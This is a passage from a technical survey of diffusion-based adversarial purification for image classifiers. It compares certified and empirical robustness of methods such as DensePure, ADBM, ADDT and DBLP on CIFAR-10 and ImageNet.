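2. Add noise of that size to the image and multiply by √ᾱ_t. A clean image treated this way looks exactly like the diffusion model's training inputs.
3. Apply Tweedie's formula once and classify the result.
4. Repeat with new noise, count the votes and compute the radius. Halve it at the end to convert it to the 0-to-1 scale of the budgets.

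The usual noise levels in this literature are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on the 0-to-1 scale. On the common schedule, they correspond to t* ≈ 0.145, 0.26 and 0.40. The lowest is almost exactly the level DiffPure uses on ImageNet.

With σ = 0.25, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 14 points more than any earlier method, and clean accuracy was 82.8%. Part of the gain came from training the denoiser on many noise levels. On CIFAR-10, a standard classifier was 60.1% accurate on images noised at σ = 0.5 and then cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level. Its accuracy rose to 72.3% when the same denoising network was trained on the full range of noise levels.

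### The usual attack at t* = 0.1

The effective noise at t* = 0.1 is 0.34, or 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the purifier and classifier together label 99% of the noised copies of an image correctly, which is a good result, the certified radius is 0.17 × 2.33 ≈ 0.40. The CIFAR-10 perturbations that Liu and Wei measured at 8/255 were about 1.08 long, which is outside this radius.

| Length of δ | Length in noise standard deviations | Vote share guaranteed when p = 0.99 | p needed for a certificate |
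|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.2 | 88% | 0.88 |
| 0.40 | 2.3 | 50% | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 2.9 | 27% | 0.998 |
| 1.08 | 6.3 | 0.003% | 0.9999999999 |

To certify a length of 1.08 at this noise level, the system could make no more than one mistake in about nine billion noised copies. Confirming that would take about 60 billion copies without an error. Carlini and colleagues report processing 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card. At that speed, a single certificate would take more than two years.

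Even a radius of 1.08 would not cover the whole budget, which allows perturbations of length up to 1.74. The radius of 0.40 covers every perturbation that changes each colour value by at most about 1.8/255.

At the same p, more noise extends the proof to longer perturbations. At σ = 0.46 (t* ≈ 0.245), p = 0.99 would be enough for a perturbation of length 1.08, but few images reach such a high p under so much noise. At σ = 0.5, the CIFAR-10 system of Carlini and colleagues had 77.0% clean accuracy and 32.1% certified accuracy at radius 1.0.

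The lack of a certificate does not mean that an attack exists. DiffPure keeps about 46% accuracy under strong attacks at 8/255, where its certificate would be empty. The proof allows for a classifier whose boundary lies straight across the attacker's path, but a real purifier and classifier need not be nearly so vulnerable. The accuracy at 8/255 therefore depends on how the networks behave, which the theorem does not take into account, and only attacks can test it.

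The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 comes much closer to being certifiable. At the noise level DiffPure uses for this budget, t* = 0.075, the budget equals 3.9σ. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the procedure can certify a radius of 0.49, and about 150,000 would be enough for 0.5. Using more noise (σ = 0.25), Carlini and colleagues certified 63.0% of CIFAR-10 images at this radius with a classifier pre-trained on extra data, and 55.7% with a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone. DiffPure's accuracy under attacks at the same budget was 76% to 79%. These figures are fairly close, but the two systems differ in noise level and in voting, so they are not lower and upper bounds on the same robust accuracy.

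### One step, many steps or a consistency model

The denoiser can improve a certificate only by raising p. Under strong noise, a one-step estimate can be a blend of the plausible originals, unlike any image the classifier was trained on. The effect is easy to calculate in the one-pixel example from Li, Chen and colleagues, where the only two images are black at −1 and white at +1. If the clean image is white, the midpoint between the two is a distance of 1 away, so the certified radius can be at most 1.

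| Purifier and classifier | p at σ = 0.5 | Radius | p at σ = 1 | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step estimate; any positive value counts as white | 97.7% | 1.00 | 84.1% | 1.00 |
| One-step estimate; only values above 0.8 count as white | 92.7% | 0.73 | 46.1% | none |
| Random sampler, one run per noised copy | 96.6% | 0.91 | 77.5% | 0.76 |
| Ideal consistency model | 97.7% | 1.00 | 84.1% | 1.00 |

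A blend of black and white does no harm if the classifier assigns each grey to the nearer of the two. A white pixel's noised value is positive with probability Φ(1/σ), so the certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(Φ(1/σ)) = 1 at any noise level. If the classifier recognises only near-white pixels, the one-step estimate is often a grey it doesn't recognise, and at σ = 1 there is no certificate at all. A consistency model avoids this problem because it always returns pure black or pure white.

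Experiments with real networks show the same dependence on the classifier. Carlini and colleagues compared one-step denoising with a deterministic sampler that evaluates the network 35 times. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the sampler raised a Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but raised that of a transformer pre-trained on more data by much less, from 50.8% to 54.0%. Blur apparently reduced the transformer's accuracy less.

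The random sampler returns a sharp image, but it may be the wrong one. When the evidence favours white over black by four to one, a fifth of the runs return black. Carlini and colleagues found that full random denoising made images less recognisable than a single step did, because the diffusion model would "hallucinate" details that were not in the original.

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) dealt with this by adding a second vote inside the first. For every noised copy, it ran the random reverse process 40 times, with 10 steps each, classified the 40 results and took the majority label as that copy's label. In the one-pixel world, this recovers the full radius of 1 as the number of runs grows, because the majority picks the colour that is more likely given the evidence. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 77.8% at radius 0.5 and 67.0% at radius 1.0. More denoising steps raised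 certified accuracy with the inner vote but lowered it without.

*DensePure* also gives a reason to expect more robustness than the certificate shows. Xiao and colleagues analysed an idealised purifier that returns the most probable original. It recovers x, or some other image with the right label, whenever

⟨δ, x′ − x⟩ < ‖x′ − x‖²/2 + σ²·log(p(x)/p(x′))

for every image x′ with a different label, where p(x) here is the density of clean images. Take an attack pointing straight at an x′ that lies 4 away on the −1 to 1 scale. If both images are equally common, the purifier withstands a perturbation up to 2 long. If x is ten times as common, the limit is 2.07 at t* = 0.1 and 2.87 at t* = 0.3. The same condition holds around every other image of the right class, and the safe region is the union of all these pieces. A perturbation can therefore be harmless even when the purifier returns a different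 picture, such as another cat. Nobody knows the density of natural images, so this remains an explanation, and the published certificates for *DensePure* come from the Gaussian vote.

In a certificate based on the vote, only the noise added to the input counts towards σ. Although the reverse noise hindered attackers in the experiments, it can lower p. A reverse-only purifier adds no noise to the input, so it gets no certificate of this kind.

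Consistency Purification, the method of Li, Chen and colleagues, needs one network evaluation per copy, like one-step denoising. Its difficulty is that a sharp output may be the wrong image. They fine-tuned the consistency model to lower a perceptual distance, which compares the features that a trained network extracts from two images. On 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, the certified accuracies were:

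- 55.6% for one-step DDPM
- 60.4% for a multi-step deterministic sampler
- 59.8% for the consistency model
- 62.4% for the consistency model after fine-tuning.

With 500 images, the sampling error is about two points, so the middle two results are effectively tied. Fine-tuning with squared error gave 59.8%, which was no gain. Expected squared error is lowest when the model outputs the average of the plausible originals, so training on it moves the model back towards the blends it was meant to avoid. Li, Chen and colleagues had no suitable model for full-size ImageNet pictures and tested only 100 images at 64×64 pixels, where certified accuracy at radius 0.25 rose from 15% to 21%.

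### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to match *DensePure* with less computation. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour et al., 2025) keeps one-step denoising and trains the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors. For each training image, the method starts from random noise, adjusts the noise by gradient ascent to make the denoised image hard to classify, and trains the classifier on that image.

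In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) drop the separate denoiser. Their network first learns to give similar internal representations to points on the same deterministic path from noisy to clean, then learns to classify noisy images directly. They report an average gain on ImageNet of 5.3% over the method of Carlini and colleagues, and up to 11.6% at larger radii, with one 85th of the computation.

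| Certified accuracy on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise, 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| One-step diffusion denoising, 2022 (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| *DensePure*, 2022 (Xiao and colleagues) | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Classifier trained on bad denoising, 2025 (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

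Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so their results have a sampling error of about five percentage points and are hard to distinguish from those of *DensePure*. They also used a much smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues. In their set-up, plain one-step denoising reached 62% at radius 0.5, and 68% after ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images, so the gain from their training is clearer than the table suggests.

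*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, May 2026) still lists *DensePure* as the best ImageNet result at radii 1.0 and 2.0. Its own method fits a Gaussian cloud to each class in the feature space of a pre-trained network and derives a radius from the margin between classes, without voting. This method reached 45.7% and 31.1% at those radii, and 78.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, compared with about 63% for diffusion-based smoothing. But the radius also depends on how fast the features can change near the image, a rate the method estimates by sampling. If the estimate is too low, the radius is too large, so the CIFAR-10 figure is not proven in the same sense as a smoothing certificate.

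### The price of a certificate

*DensePure* at its main settings evaluates the diffusion model 400 times for each noised copy, or four million times for an image with 10,000 copies. Emmanouilidis and colleagues timed certification on ImageNet at 36 minutes per image for *DensePure*, 26 minutes for one-step diffusion denoising and 3 minutes for plain smoothing. The small gap between the first two times suggests that they ran *DensePure* with far fewer steps or votes than its best results required. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear version of the network and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up.

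Predicting a label takes less computation than certifying it. With 100 copies, the 2019 ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image, but it abstained on 12% of images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions by bringing the vote close to a tie with a perturbation just inside the radius. For a content filter, the damage depends on whether the operator blocks undecided images or lets them through.

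The Gaussian certificate covers ℓ2 perturbations and gives only weak guarantees for the ℓ∞ budgets used in most attack tests. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 8/255 in only about 1,000 of an ImageNet image's 150,528 colour values. A perturbation that changes every value by 4/255 has an ℓ2 norm of 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the table.

The proof also requires the same σ for the clean and the perturbed image. A purifier that chooses its noise level based on the input, as SSNI does, breaks this condition. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explores certification without a single global noise level, again using a diffusion model as the denoiser. The certificate does not protect a system whose random draws the attacker can predict, because the theorem covers the vote over all possible noise, while a deployed system counts votes from only a finite sample.

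## Can the remaining shift be corrected?

A noise predictor cancels a perturbation in one step only if it predicts the drawn noise plus δ/σ, but in ordinary training the target is the drawn noise alone. The most direct correction is to train the network on noised attacked images and add δ/σ to the target. ADBM and ADDT do this for ordinary diffusion models, and DBLP does it for a model that denoises in a few steps. An older approach keeps the network unchanged and steers the reverse process towards the incoming image, which risks bringing the perturbation back.

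### A path that ends without the shift

ADBM, the Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model of Li, Sun and colleagues, keeps DiffPure's procedure and changes only the network's weights. Write x_t^a for the attacked image noised to level t, so that x_t^a = √ᾱ_t·(x + δ) + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε. The reverse process starts at t* with the whole shift in the picture and should end with none. ADBM lays a path between these two points:

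x_t^d = x_t^a − k_t·δ, with k_t = 0 at t* and k_t = 1 at t = 0

Many sequences k_t meet the two end conditions. A further requirement singles one out: the defender does not know δ, so the rule for moving from one step to the next must not contain it. In an ordinary diffusion model, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of x_{t−1} when x_t and the clean image are known. It is a Gaussian whose mean is a weighted sum of the two. On the new path the mean gains a term in δ, and Li, Sun and colleagues set its coefficient to zero. With α_t = 1−β_t, this gives

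√α_t·(√α_t·k_{t−1} − k_t)/(1−α_t) = (√ᾱ_{t−1} − k_{t−1})/(1−ᾱ_{t−1})

The equation is easier to solve for the part of the shift that is still in the picture, c_t = √ᾱ_t − k_t. In terms of c_t it becomes

c_t·√ᾱ_t/(1−ᾱ_t) = c_{t−1}·√ᾱ_{t−1}/(1−ᾱ_{t−1})

so this quantity has the same value at every step. At t*, where k_t = 0, it equals ᾱ/(1−ᾱ), and therefore

k_t = √ᾱ_t − ᾱ·(1−ᾱ_t) / (√ᾱ_t·(1−ᾱ))

At t = 0 the second term vanishes and k_t = 1, as required.

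Relative to the image's scale, the fraction of the shift left on the path at level t is c_t/√ᾱ_t = σ_t²/σ², where σ_t is the effective noise at that level. A fully off-manifold shift shrinks in the same way in the random sampler when the network treats all of it as noise. ADBM trains the network to treat the whole perturbation as noise, including the on-manifold part that an ordinary denoiser would keep.

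Tweedie's formula recovers x from a picture on this path only if the network outputs

ε + (ᾱ/(1−ᾱ))·√((1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t)·δ

which is ADBM's training target. At t* the factor in front of δ is √(ᾱ/(1−ᾱ)), exactly what the one-step identity demands. The table follows the path from step 100.

| Step | Share of δ left on ADBM's path | Multiple of δ in the training target | Share of δ left under DDIM with perfect estimates of x |
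|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 2.9 | 100% |
| 80 | 64% | 2.4 | 80% |
| 60 | 37% | 1.8 | 61% |
| 40 | 17% | 1.2 | 42% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.7 | 23% |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The last column matters because Li, Sun and colleagues run ADBM with five DDIM steps. Under DDIM the shift shrinks in proportion to σ_t, not σ_t², even if the network guesses the clean image perfectly each time. At step 40 the network's input contains 42% of δ, although its training inputs at that level contained at most 17%. The path fits only the random sampler or a single DDIM step, although Li, Sun and colleagues say that any sampler works without modification. The mismatch seems to do little harm in practice. Robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 was 47.7% with either two or five steps, and 45.7% with one.

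### What the network learns from attacks

Each training update goes as follows:

1. Take a clean image and draw a purification level between steps 100 and 200, a noise level t below it, and a noise vector ε.
2. Hold t and ε fixed. With three PGD steps, find the perturbation within 8/255 that most raises a classifier's loss on the one-step estimate of the clean image.
3. Place the picture on the path and adjust the diffusion model towards the target above. The classifier's weights do not change.

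Li, Sun and colleagues started from a pre-trained diffusion model and made 30,000 such updates, about a tenth of the original training. Fixing the randomness during the search serves the same purpose as in the fixed-noise test. With both t and ε fixed, average robust accuracy over three kinds of attack was 53.5%, compared with 49.1% for DiffPure. It was 50.2% when they redrew either t or ε during the search, and 50.1% when they made the perturbations without the classifier. Most of the gain over DiffPure therefore disappeared without fixed t, fixed ε or the classifier.

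The Gaussian case gives an idea of what such training can achieve. Suppose clean images have variance λ in some direction, and the training attacks shift them along it by random amounts with variance a², independent of the image. The best estimate then keeps a share

λ / (λ + a² + σ²)

of a shift, instead of λ/(λ + σ²). Training on attacks therefore acts like extra noise in the attacked directions, except that it does not hide anything. With a = 0.5 at t* = 0.1, the share left falls from 8% to 2.7% where λ = 0.01, and from 90% to 73% where λ = 1. The same factor shrinks real detail, so the correction still costs some fidelity. Real attacks depend on the image. A network can do better than this formula if that dependence is predictable, and worse if the attacker departs from it.

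### ADBM's two theorems

The first theorem concerns a purifier with one DDIM step. Let η be the training loss, meaning the squared error in the predicted target averaged over the T noise levels from 0 to t*. Then

E‖x̂ − x‖² ≤ σ²·T·η

The proof uses the one-step identity, by which the squared distance from the clean image equals σ² times the loss at the starting level, and the fact that one level's loss can be at most T times the average. Li, Sun and colleagues conclude that ADBM removes adversarial perturbations perfectly if the loss goes to zero, whereas DiffPure's bound always exceeds ‖δ‖.

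The loss cannot reach zero, however, because several clean images could have produced the same noisy picture. Even without an attack, a denoiser at step 100 leaves roughly 7% of the noise variance, or about 215 over 3,072 colour values. The fraction is larger at lower noise levels. With η = 215 and T = 100, the theorem allows a distance of about 50 on the −1 to 1 scale, which is more than the roughly 39 between two unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures.

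The loss in the theorem must also be the loss on the perturbation that the attacker eventually uses. A small loss on the training attacks does not guarantee a small loss on that perturbation, which would have to be proved to establish robustness. The contrast with DiffPure also shows little, because the same proof would apply to DiffPure if its network had a small loss on the same target.

The second theorem states that, with infinitely many reverse steps, ADBM is more likely than DiffPure to return an attacked image to a clean one. The proof assumes that, at every step, ADBM is on its path x_t^d and DiffPure is at x_t^a, the noised attacked image with its full shift. This requires ADBM's network to remove δ as intended and DiffPure's to remove none of it. But Liu and Wei found that an ordinary purifier leaves only about 23% of a random perturbation's length. The justification is that a reverse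 process with infinitely many steps retraces the forward one, but this holds only when the process starts from the distribution the network learned, and DiffPure's network learned the distribution of clean images.

The final comparison in the proof also puts ADBM's advantage at the wrong end of denoising. It compares ‖√(1−ᾱ_t)·ε + k_t·δ‖ for ADBM with ‖√(1−ᾱ_t)·ε + √ᾱ_t·δ‖ for DiffPure. Since k_t rises from 0 to 1 during denoising, ADBM's advantage is largest at the start, when both purifiers start from the same noisy picture, and disappears at the end, when ADBM should have removed δ completely. Replacing k_t with c_t would put the advantage at the end, but the proof would still assume that ADBM succeeds. The case for ADBM over DiffPure therefore rests on experiments.

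### ADBM's results

Li, Sun and colleagues tested both purifiers with their 200-step averaged attack and ran each with five DDIM steps. They trained ADBM only on ℓ∞ perturbations. The other attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 1 and an ℓ1 budget of 12, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values. The last column shows the adversarially trained classifier with the highest ℓ∞ accuracy in their comparison. They tested that classifier with AutoAttack.

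| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | ADBM | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.5% | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 70.7% |
| ℓ1, 12 | 44.3% | 49.6% | 8.5% |
| ℓ2, 1 | 60.8% | 63.3% | 29.0% |
| Average of the three attacks | 49.1% | 53.5% | 36.1% |

The spread over three runs on 512 images was about two points, so no single row is decisive. The average also rose on three other data sets, by 5.2 points on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 3.8 on Tiny-ImageNet and 3.0 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Such consistent gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The gains on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks show that the network did not merely memorise the ℓ∞ attacks it was trained on, a common failure of adversarially trained classifiers.

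A defender could also make DiffPure more robust by adding more noise. With five DDIM steps, noising to step 130 instead of step 100 raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 42.16% to 47.85%, which matches ADBM at 8/255. But clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points, from 92.38% to 89.84%, whereas ADBM lost 0.6 points. ADBM therefore gives about the same robustness as 30 extra noising steps while keeping roughly two more points of clean accuracy, much as the Gaussian formula would suggest.

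### Reshaping perturbations to look Gaussian

ADDT (Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training), from Liu, Liu and colleagues, addresses a possible problem that ADBM does not. Diffusion models are built to remove Gaussian noise, so training them directly on adversarial perturbations, which are not Gaussian, may damage them. ADDT alternates between searching for perturbations and updating the diffusion model. As in ADBM, the search raises a fixed classifier's loss on the one-step estimate of the clean image. It refines each perturbation five times.

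Before training on a perturbation, ADDT applies rank-based Gaussian mapping. It draws a Gaussian array of the same size, sorts both arrays, and replaces the smallest value in δ with the smallest Gaussian value, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. The result g(δ) has Gaussian values in an adversarial arrangement. If δ moved half the colour values up by the full budget and the other half down, g(δ) would still have a correlation of about 0.8 with it. The training input is

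x_t′ = √ᾱ_t·x + √(1−ᾱ_t)·[√(1−λ_t²)·ε + λ_t·g(δ)]

Because the squared weights inside the brackets sum to one, the total noise is the same as in ordinary training. The network has to remove all of it, including g(δ). The weight λ_t is 0.03/σ_t, capped at 0.3, so at every level above about step 27 the perturbation has a standard deviation of 0.03 per colour value relative to the picture (just under 4/255 on the 0-to-1 scale). ADBM's training shift shrinks as the noise level falls, while ADDT's stays the same size over most of the steps, so ADDT does not depend on a particular sampler.

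The mapping helps preserve the model's ability to generate images. The Fréchet Inception Distance of generated images (lower is better) was 3.2 for the original diffusion model, 5.2 after ADDT, and 13.6 after the same training without the mapping.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ADDT raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 55.96% to 62.11% under PGD with 20 steps and 10 noise draws. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.26% to 89.94%. Under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws, robust accuracy rose from 48.93% to 55.76%. The gain did not shrink under the stronger attack, which suggests that ADDT improved the removal of perturbations and did not just make the gradient harder to follow. The fixed-noise test supports this, since the retrained models were also more robust when the attacker knew every random draw. Li, Sun and colleagues did not run that test on ADBM.

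In control experiments, Liu, Liu and colleagues gave a DDPM purifier the same extra training on clean images, and its robust accuracy stayed at 47.27%. Training on perturbations chosen to increase the squared reconstruction error gave 46.97%, while training on perturbations chosen with the classifier gave 51.46%. Both groups found that the classifier is essential. An on-manifold shift is dangerous because of its effect on the classifier, and the diffusion model can't learn which shifts are dangerous without the classifier.

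### The bridge in a few-step model

Huang and colleagues use ADBM's k_t in DBLP, which purifies an image in about 0.2 seconds. DBLP uses a latent consistency model built on the image generator Stable Diffusion. An encoder compresses the image into a smaller code, the consistency model maps the noisy code directly to a clean one, and a decoder turns the clean code back into an image.

As the noise shrinks to zero, a consistency model's outputs for an attacked code and its clean counterpart come to differ by the whole perturbation, but Huang and colleagues want both outputs to be the clean code. ADBM's path resolves this conflict because the shift is gone by the time the noise reaches zero. The training combines two losses. One penalizes differences between the model's outputs at two points on the path 20 noise levels apart, and the other penalizes differences between the output and the clean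 code.

DBLP also feeds the model edge maps of the attacked image to preserve detail. These maps give the perturbation another way into the model, although blurring the image at several scales before extracting the edges should weaken it.

On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues report 77% to 78% clean accuracy. Their robust accuracy at 4/255 was 75.6% under 100-step PGD and 74.8% under AutoAttack, and at 8/255 it was 74.2% under 200-step PGD. They don't mention averaging over the purifier's random draws or taking gradients through the purifier. Doubling the perturbation budget lowered PGD accuracy by only 1.4 points, which usually means that the attack has stopped finding better perturbations. Under the 200-step averaged attack, the accuracy of ADDT's ImageNet purifier fell from 80.20% on clean images to 35.83% at 4/255.

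In the same tests, the bridge helped only a little, raising the result under PGD from 73.5% with ordinary consistency training to 75.6%. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues list an average of 60.73%, seven points above ADBM, but don't name the attack. The figures they list for ADBM and DiffPure come from the much stronger test of Li, Sun and colleagues, so the lead over ADBM may come from the difference in attacks.

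### Steering towards the attacked image

Wang and colleagues' guided purification tries to correct the damage that noise does to the image. At every reverse step, it noises the attacked image to the current level and moves the partly denoised image towards it, measuring closeness by squared distance or structural similarity. They reasoned that the attacked image is close to the clean one, so a purified image that stays near the attacked image will also stay near the clean one. They warned that with too strong a pull "even the adversarial perturbation is preserved", so they made the strength proportional to σ_t. The pull is therefore strong while noise covers the perturbation and weak once the perturbation is exposed.

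This schedule may help less than it seems. If the target image gets fresh noise at each step, the noise partly cancels over many steps, but the shift √ᾱ_t·δ always points in the same direction, so its effect accumulates.

Measured robustness fell sharply as the tests improved. Wang and colleagues reported 90.1% on CIFAR-10 against attackers unaware of the purifier, and about 79.6% under BPDA with averaging. Liu, Liu and colleagues measured 40.97% with exact gradients and 10 draws. The stronger attack of Li, Sun and colleagues reduced robustness to 22.07%, about 20 points below DiffPure.

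Guidance probably does not explain the whole gap, because the purifiers also differ in how much noise they add. The published CIFAR-10 settings of Wang and colleagues use two rounds of 50 steps or four of 36, which in total add only a little more than half the noise variance of DiffPure's single pass to step 100. When Liu, Liu and colleagues switched guidance off and kept everything else the same, robust accuracy was 40.82%, almost the same as the 40.97% with squared-distance guidance. Structural-similarity guidance gave 38.18%. So guidance did not help against that attack, and it may have hurt a little. The low noise probably explains more of the poor result than guidance does.

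### Guidance without the perturbation

Song, Lai and colleagues, in *MimicDiffusion*, try to keep the guidance but remove δ from it. The gradient of the squared distance between the current estimate x̂ and the attacked image is 2(x̂ − x − δ), which contains the perturbation. They replace the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences, whose gradient at each colour value is the sign of x̂ − x − δ, either +1 or −1. This equals the sign of x̂ − x wherever the estimate differs from the clean value by more than the attack budget, so at those values the attacked image gives the same guidance as the clean one. The reverse process also starts from pure noise, so the attacked image enters only through the guidance.

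The argument fails once the estimate gets close to the clean image. A typical purified CIFAR-10 image is off by about 0.065 per colour value on the 0-to-1 scale, about twice the usual budget. If these errors were Gaussian, more than a third of them would be smaller than the budget, where the sign can be wrong. Song, Lai and colleagues enlarge both images fourfold with bicubic interpolation before comparing them, reasoning that this increases the distance. But bicubic interpolation is linear in the pixel values, so it enlarges the perturbation along with the difference. They also switch guidance off for the last fifth of the process, which may do more to limit the problem.

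They report 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, less than a point below clean accuracy. The figure comes from AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, the combination that overstated DiffPure's robustness by more than 20 points. The purifier also uses a sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so even an exact gradient would not help the attacker. A fair test would have to replace the sign with a smooth approximation. An ablation complicates this explanation, because robust accuracy was only 22.78% with absolute distances but without the enlarged images. Part of the attack therefore did succeed, perhaps a part that needs no gradients.

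*Diffusion Models Demand Contrastive Guidance for Adversarial Purification to Advance* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) guides purification with a contrastive loss instead of using the attacked image as a target. The loss falls as an image becomes more similar to a "positive" partner and rises as it becomes more similar to "negative" ones. The positive partner can be the same image one reverse step earlier, and the negatives can be other images in the batch.

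They analyse this in a simple two-class model in which an image is y·μ plus Gaussian noise, y is +1 or −1, and μ is the direction that separates the classes. If the score is exact and the encoder already computes ⟨x, μ⟩, the positive part of the guidance is 2⟨x, μ⟩·μ. It pushes the image further towards whichever class it already leans to, which helps as long as the attack has not changed that lean. The attack does not change it in their model, because it exploits noise that the classifier picked up from its training examples, and that noise is almost at right angles to μ. If an on-manifold attack moved the image past the midpoint along μ, the guidance would push it further towards the wrong class. Huang and colleagues list the method at 41.70% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 8/255, under 200-step PGD.

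### The price of a correction

Purification was originally appealing because the purifier's training involved neither the attack nor the classifier. ADBM and ADDT use both in training, though the dependence on a particular classifier is mild. An ADBM purifier trained with one WideResNet and placed in front of another averaged 52.9% over the three attacks, against 53.1% for one trained directly with the second network. When the second network was a vision transformer, the figures were 43.2% and 45.1%, and DiffPure had 39.5%.

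Larger images are a more serious limit. The table shows robust accuracy before and after correction, under ℓ∞ attacks with 200 steps and 20 noise draws.

| Correction | Data set and budget | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBM | SVHN, 8/255 | 39.7% | 47.9% |
| ADBM | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| ADDT | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.93% | 55.76% |
| ADBM | ImageNet, 100 classes, 4/255 | 22.2% | 25.2% |
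| ADDT | ImageNet, 1,000 classes, 4/255 | 35.31% | 35.83% |

ADDT's gain on full ImageNet is half a point, well within the sampling error for about a thousand images. Liu, Liu and colleagues suspect that retraining at this scale needs a larger model and more data, as adversarial training does. They gave their ImageNet diffusion model only 12 epochs of ordinary training before the correction.

Whether a gain of a few points justifies the retraining also depends on the attacker. Li, Sun and colleagues found little left to correct when the attacker could not compute gradients through the purifier. They tested three attacks that only query the system and one that transfers perturbations from the undefended classifier. On SVHN, DiffPure averaged 92.20% accuracy against these attacks, compared with 93.93% on clean images, and ADBM averaged 93.21%. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure averaged 90.89% and ADBM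 averaged 91.16%.
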